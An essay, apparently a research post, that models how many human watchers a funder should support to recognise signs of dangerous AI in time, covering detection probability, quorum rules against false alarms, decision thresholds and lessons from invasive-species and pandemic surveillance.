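Whether watchers notice a threat in time depends on how many watchers there are, how well they recognise signs of it, and how long they have. A simple model combines these factors, but its figures are only illustrations because nobody has measured most of them for AI.

### The chance of recognising a sign in time

Suppose a sign has appeared, and each watcher has a chance *q* of recognising it in any one year. The watchers have to report it while others still have time to decide and respond, so they have

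**k = W − A − R years.**

In a given year, each watcher misses the sign with probability 1 − *q*. If the watchers are independent, *n* of them have *nk* separate chances in *k* years, and the sign goes unreported only if every chance fails. The probability that someone recognises it in time is therefore

**P = 1 − (1 − q)^(nk).**

With *q* = 0.1 and *k* = 2, one watcher has a 19 percent chance, ten have 88 percent and twenty have 98.5 percent. The second ten add only about 11 percentage points.

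Since the formula multiplies *n* by *k*, doubling the time helps as much as doubling the staff. Ten watchers with two years do as well as twenty with one. If ten watchers have one year, an agreement that cuts the decision delay A by a year helps as much as adding ten watchers.

### When to stop adding watchers

It makes sense to add watchers as long as the next one is worth more than they cost. Let *V* be the expected value of recognising the sign in time, after allowing for the chance that the threat never comes or that nobody acts on the report. The *n*th watcher is then worth

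**V × q₁ × (1 − q₁)^(n−1),**

where *q*₁ is one watcher's chance of recognising the sign within the *k* years, here 19 percent. The formula multiplies *V* by the chance that the first *n* − 1 watchers all miss the sign and the *n*th sees it.

If *V* is $1 billion, the first watcher is worth $190 million, the tenth $28.5 million, the 17th $6.5 million and the 18th $5.3 million. If a watcher costs $6 million over 20 years, the best number is 17. AI testing organisations now spend roughly $670,000 a year per person. At that rate, a watcher would cost $13.4 million over 20 years, and the best number would fall to 13.

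If timely recognition is worth a thousand times more, the best number of watchers rises only to 50. The number grows with the logarithm of the stakes, by about 11 watchers for each tenfold increase. Growth is this slow because a new watcher matters only if everyone else has missed the sign, which is very unlikely with 50 watchers.

This supports a small tracking effort, but it depends on knowing *q*. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01. The best number of watchers is then 28 at the lower stakes and 369 at the higher, because a funder with a lot to lose has to allow for signs that are very hard to see. Uncertainty about difficulty also makes returns diminish more slowly in Cotton-Barratt's model of safety research. A funder who doesn't know how good the watchers are should therefore either hire more of them or find out how good they are.

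The best number of watchers also changes with the time available. The table keeps *q* at 0.1, *V* at $1 billion and the cost at $6 million.

| Time available (k) | Best number of watchers | Chance of recognition in time |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0 | 0 |
| Two months | 61 | 66% |
| One year | 27 | 94% |
| Two years | 17 | 97% |
| Five years | 9 | 99% |
| Ten years | 5 | 99.5% |

A short warning calls for many watchers, unless it is shorter than about three weeks. In that case, even the first watcher has too small a chance of success to be worth the money.

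If *k* is zero or negative, a funder should pay for shortening R or A first, and for watchers once *k* is positive.

### Several places, shared blind spots and access

The basic model assumes that every watcher can see the sign. In practice, the sign may appear in any of several places, such as published models, unreleased models or records of accidents. If 20 watchers divide evenly among four places, only five are looking in the right one, and the group's chance of recognising the sign falls from 98.5 to 65 percent.

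The sign is rarely equally likely to appear in each place. If the chances for the four places are 70, 20, 9 and 1 percent, applying the same stopping rule to each gives 15 watchers for the first, nine for the second, five for the third and none for the fourth. The total is 29 instead of 17, with a 90 percent chance of recognizing the sign in time. The fourth place gets no watcher because one there would cost $6 million and be worth about $2 million.

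Watchers may also share a blind spot. If there is a chance *b* that a whole group is looking for the wrong kind of sign, its probability of success becomes

**(1 − b) × P.**

With *b* = 0.3, a group of 20 has a 69 percent chance of seeing the sign, and adding more people cannot raise it above 70 percent. If the same 20 people worked in two groups of ten with different methods and unrelated blind spots, the chance that at least one group saw the sign would be 85 percent. The groups watching the ozone layer had different instruments, but none expected a hole over Antarctica, so their blind spots were only partly separate. New watchers should therefore come from a different field or use different data where possible.

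Access to unreleased models can be worth more than extra staff. If it raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.3, five watchers with access have the same 97 percent chance as 17 without it. A funder who could negotiate that access for less than the cost of 12 watchers should do so first. An epidemic study supports this. *Feasibility of wastewater-based detection of emergent pandemics through a global network* found that testing aircraft wastewater would have been very unlikely to reveal COVID-19 by the time people in Wuhan, who were close to the first patients, detected and reported it.

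A better test helps only if watchers can afford to use it widely enough. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues warn in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance* (2019) that new tests for plant and animal diseases may cost too much to use on as many samples as early detection requires. Suppose an AI test doubles *q* from 0.1 to 0.2 but triples the cost of each watcher. For the same money, one watcher with the test has a 36 percent chance of detection over two years, while three watchers without it together have a 47 percent chance.

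### Why many watchers need a rule for agreement

More watchers also make more mistakes. If each has a 2 percent chance a year of reporting a threat that isn't there, one watcher raises a false alarm about every 50 years. The chance that at least one of 30 watchers does so in a given year is

**1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45 percent.**

About 65 people now track progress towards AGI. With that many watchers, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm in a given year would be 73 percent, so a government that acted on any single report would be responding to a false alarm in most years.

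One remedy is to act only when several watchers agree. Suppose further checking clears up a false report within a year, but a watcher who has recognised a real sign keeps reporting it. With 30 watchers and *q* = 0.1, the chances are as follows.

| Reports needed | False alarm in a given year | Real sign confirmed within one year | Real sign confirmed within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 96% | 99.8% |
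| 2 | 12% | 82% | 99% |
| 3 | 2% | 59% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 35% | 85% |

Requiring three reports removes nearly all the false alarms. It lowers detection by about six percentage points if the watchers have two years and by 37 points if they have only one, so a group with little time has to accept more false alarms.

A simple majority would be a bad rule here, because the chance that 16 of the 30 watchers would agree within two years of a real sign is less than one in 30,000. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) gives a general rule that the share of members who must agree should lie between the rate at which individuals raise false alarms and the rate at which they recognise real threats. In this example the rates are 2 and 19 percent, so the threshold can be anywhere from one to five reports out of 30. In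 one of the paper's simulations, large groups that followed the majority were right only 30 percent of the time, while groups that acted once 3.5 percent of members agreed became almost always right as they grew.

Their result assumes that members judge independently. According to *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, when animals all receive the same cue, small groups often decide best, because the shared cue dominates in a large group. If 30 AI watchers read the same misleading test score, their 30 reports may be little more informative than one. A few people judging each piece of evidence separately may be enough. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* found that pooling radiologists' judgements increased correct detections and reduced false ones, but that the gains levelled off at about nine people.

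Watchers can also limit false alarms without adding staff by waiting for a sign to persist, though the wait uses up part of *k*. *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* illustrates a rule that declares an outbreak only after the estimated probability has stayed above a threshold for several days in a row.

### When to act on a report

Even a report that several watchers agree on may be wrong, so the people who receive it need to know how probable a threat must be before they respond. They should respond when

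**probability × avoidable loss > cost of responding.**

Weather forecasters have used a version of this rule since the 1950s. *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues) traces it to a 1952 paper by Thompson, who assumed that protection prevents the whole loss. In 1976, Murphy extended it to protection that prevents only part of the loss, which is the more realistic case for AI.

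Roulston and Smith apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Each alarm costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 an hour, or $60 in all, and might save three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore call the villagers whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, even if up to 90 percent of his alarms are false.

Different responses to the same threat have different thresholds. Suppose a dangerous AI would do $10 trillion of damage. Tighter security costs $1 billion and would prevent a tenth of the damage, so it is worth paying for at any probability above 0.1 percent. Halting development costs $1 trillion and would prevent half, so it needs a probability above 20 percent. (These figures are invented too.)

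Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a real sign appeared two years ago. Tighter security is already justified before anyone reports. Whether to halt depends on how many of the 30 watchers in the earlier example report the sign:

| Watchers reporting, out of 30 | Probability that the threat is real |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 75% |

Three reports are just enough to justify halting. If only one watcher reports the sign, the probability falls from 5 percent to 0.2 percent, because the other 29 have had two years to see it and haven't. In the first few weeks, their silence would be much weaker evidence. Watchers should therefore publish who has looked and found nothing, as well as who is worried.

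The right threshold is higher if false alarms make people stop listening. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that the share of people who obey a warning equals the probability at which forecasters issue it. If forecasters warn at 10 percent, only 10 percent of people obey. Under this assumption, the best threshold rises to about 58 percent even when responding costs almost nothing. Britain's severe weather service used 60 percent for its early warnings.

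That assumption seems too pessimistic, given how many people still respond to tornado warnings. Roulston and Smith admit that nobody knows the true relationship well. In their model, when high forecast probabilities are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces total costs by less than 5 percent. AI watchers are probably closer to this situation, so they have only a weak reason to withhold an uncertain report.

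Watchers can report a probability and let each listener decide whether to act, instead of choosing a single threshold for everyone. Howard and colleagues asked nearly 500 firms in and near Dallas and Fort Worth what they would do about a tornado. After an ordinary warning, 80 percent said they would take costly steps. If the warning gave a 25 percent chance of a tornado, only 19 percent would, and at 50 percent about half would. The researchers estimated that warnings with probabilities would save between $2.3 billion and $7.6 billion a year across the United States. Firms may not do what they say in a survey, but the answers suggest that they can use a probability.

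People who receive a report can act on it or wait for a better one. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast* (2020) extends the rule to this choice. The choice depends on how much better the next forecast is likely to be and how much people gain by acting sooner. A government whose response takes five years has less reason to wait than a company that can switch off a model in an afternoon.

### What research on invasive species and epidemics adds

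Ecologists have studied a very similar problem. In *Streamlining 'search and destroy'*, Hauser and McCarthy (2009) worked out how much effort to spend looking for an invasive plant at each of many sites. Searching costs money, but a plant that searchers miss will spread and cost much more to remove.

A later presentation by Hauser, McCarthy and colleagues, *Resource allocation for efficient environmental management*, gives the formula for the best effort at a site:

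**x = ln(λpR) / λ, if λpR is greater than 1, and otherwise zero.**

Here *p* is the chance that the plant is there, *R* is the loss from missing it (not the response time), and λ measures how quickly searching finds it. In the first watcher example, λ is 0.21 per watcher, and the expected loss *pR* is $1 billion, or 167 times the cost of a watcher. The formula gives 16.9, close to the 17 found by adding watchers one at a time. It also has the same logarithm and gives the same rule for leaving some places unwatched.

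The researchers applied this to orange hawkweed, a weed on the Bogong High Plains in the Australian state of Victoria. On their map, the best search time ranges from almost nothing to 20 minutes per four-hectare site, depending on how likely the weed is to grow there and how hard the vegetation is to search. They also measured how the chance of finding the weed rose with search time. A funder could estimate *q* for AI watchers in a similar way, for example by giving them data from past models with known faults and counting how many faults each watcher finds.

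Other studies relax different assumptions:

- Guillera-Arroita, Hauser and McCarthy (2014), in *Optimal surveillance strategy for invasive species management when surveys stop after detection*, let searchers leave a site as soon as they find the species. In some of their examples, this halved the total cost of searching and control. AI watchers can likewise stop looking for a sign once they have confirmed it, and move to the next.
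- Epanchin-Niell, Haight and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal surveillance and eradication of invasive species in heterogeneous landscapes*, consider species that keep arriving, so the search never ends. They found that allowing for differences between sites in sampling costs and in how readily the species establishes itself could greatly reduce costs.
- *Approaches for estimating benefits and costs of interventions in plant biosecurity* reports that a pest's growth rate affects the best number of traps. A slow pest needs few because there is plenty of time to remove it, and a very fast one may need few because it soon reaches a trap anyway. Pests that grow at an intermediate rate may need the most.

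These models are less useful for judging what happens after detection. Epanchin-Niell et al. (2013) point out that earlier studies generally assumed control was certain to work once attempted. For AI, this would mean assuming that people will listen to the warning and that a solution exists.

The most useful result for working out the number of watchers comes from epidemic monitoring. In *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks*, St-Onge, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked how many airports would have to test wastewater from arriving aircraft to catch a new disease early. They simulated outbreaks starting in each of more than 3,200 areas of the world, with people travelling on the real airline network. The disease resembled COVID-19, and each infected person infected two others on average. An infected traveller on an international flight to a testing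 airport had a 16 percent chance of being detected, which corresponds to sampling about half of those flights.

A network of 20 well-chosen airports detected outbreaks only about 20 percent more slowly than a network of all the world's international airports, which would number in the thousands. Going from 20 airports to 40 cut detection time by less than 10 percent. Three ways of choosing the airports gave similar results.

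The returns fall so quickly partly because epidemics grow exponentially. If the chance of detecting each infected traveller halves, twice as many must travel before one is detected, but infections here double about every 3.4 days, so the delay is short. St-Onge and colleagues also applied the model to the Alpha variant of COVID-19, which Britain reported on 14 December 2020. Their 20 airports would probably have found it by 29 October with a 16 percent chance of detection, and by 13 November with a 4 percent chance.

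Detection times varied widely around the average. An outbreak in Geneva took about 14 days to detect, one in Kalemie in the Democratic Republic of the Congo took 67, and outbreaks in some parts of Central Africa took around 100. Choosing airports to catch African outbreaks sooner made the network slower elsewhere. The model also leaves out false positives, including those from aircraft tanks not cleaned between flights, so it can't be used to estimate how many false alarms 20 airports would raise.

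The same reasoning applies if a sign of dangerous AI also grows exponentially. If the sign doubled as fast as METR's time horizon did up to early 2026, watchers who are half as sensitive would recognise it only about four and a half months later. This weakens the case for a very large group, unless *k* is so short that a few months matter.

### Applying the model to AI

No one has published good estimates of W, A, R or *q* for AI, so the following ranges are judgements. Suppose the next important sign appears around the end of 2026, and AGI comes in 2027, 2030 or 2038, with probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 percent. That would give roughly one, four or 12 years of warning.

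Suppose also there is an even chance that companies can deal with the threat themselves, which takes about seven months, including the time to decide. Otherwise the response needs a new law or treaty and five years of research, which together take seven and a half years. Let *q* be 0.1, and let each watcher cost $13.4 million over 20 years.

The low estimate of *V* is $10 billion, which assumes a loss of $1 trillion and a 1 percent chance that timely recognition would prevent it. The high estimate is $10 trillion, which assumes a loss of $100 trillion and a 10 percent chance. The best number of watchers is 16 at the low estimate and 175 at the high one.

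| Case | Probability | k, in years | Chance with 16 watchers | Chance with 175 watchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2027, companies can respond | 5% | 0.4 | 49% | 99.9% |
| AGI in 2030, companies can respond | 15% | 3.4 | 99.7% | nearly 100% |
| AGI in 2038, companies can respond | 30% | 11.4 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| AGI in 2027 or 2030, law and research needed | 20% | below 0 | 0 | 0 |
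| AGI in 2038, law and research needed | 30% | 4.5 | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| All cases together | 100% | | 77% | 80% |

The extra 159 watchers would cost about $2.1 billion over 20 years and raise the overall chance by less than three percentage points, almost entirely because they would help if AGI comes next year. At the high value of *V*, that is still worth the money. But cutting the response from seven and a half years to three would add about 12 points, because it would give the 16 watchers a year to work if AGI comes in 2030. A funder should compare the cost of a faster response with the cost of more watchers.

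The best number of watchers is sensitive to *q*. If signs are harder to see and *q* is 0.05, the best number is 24 at the low value and 324 at the high one. If good access raises *q* to 0.3, it is 12 at the low value and 60 at the high one. The present 65 or so watchers fall between 12 and 324, as do most of the figures Hanson mentioned in 2019.

These numbers apply to signs that every watcher can see. If the sign could appear inside any of several companies, each company needs enough people with access to its own models, and the total would probably be two or three times as high. A funder who expects AGI by 2030 would also pay for fewer years, which makes each watcher cheaper and justifies a few more. But the model covers only the watchers' first report. If signs of AGI are as easy to dispute as Yudkowsky expects, years of argument may follow a quick report, and the money should go to tests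 that settle it.

### The questions a funder should answer

A funder can use the model without believing any of these figures. The order of the questions matters because the answer to an early one can make later ones irrelevant.

1. **Who would act on a report, and what would they do?** If nobody has the authority or a plan, pay for an agreement or a plan first.
2. **Is *k* likely to be above zero?** Estimate W, A and R as ranges. If the response would come too late in most cases, pay for research or preparations that shorten it, or support measures that lengthen the warning.
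3. **Where could the first sign appear, and can the watchers see it there?** Buy access before staff if access would raise *q* more cheaply.
4. **How many watchers do others already support in each place?** Count only people whose job includes reporting signs, and check whether they rely on the same data.
5. **Is the next watcher worth the cost?** Multiply the value of timely recognition by the amount the next watcher adds to the chance of it. Try several values of *q*, including a very low one.
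6. **How many watchers must agree before each response begins?** Set a low bar for cheap and reversible steps and a higher one for expensive steps, and allow for the time that agreement takes.
7. **What would change the number?** Decide beforehand which result, such as a missed sign in a trial or a new source of data, should lead to hiring more watchers or fewer.
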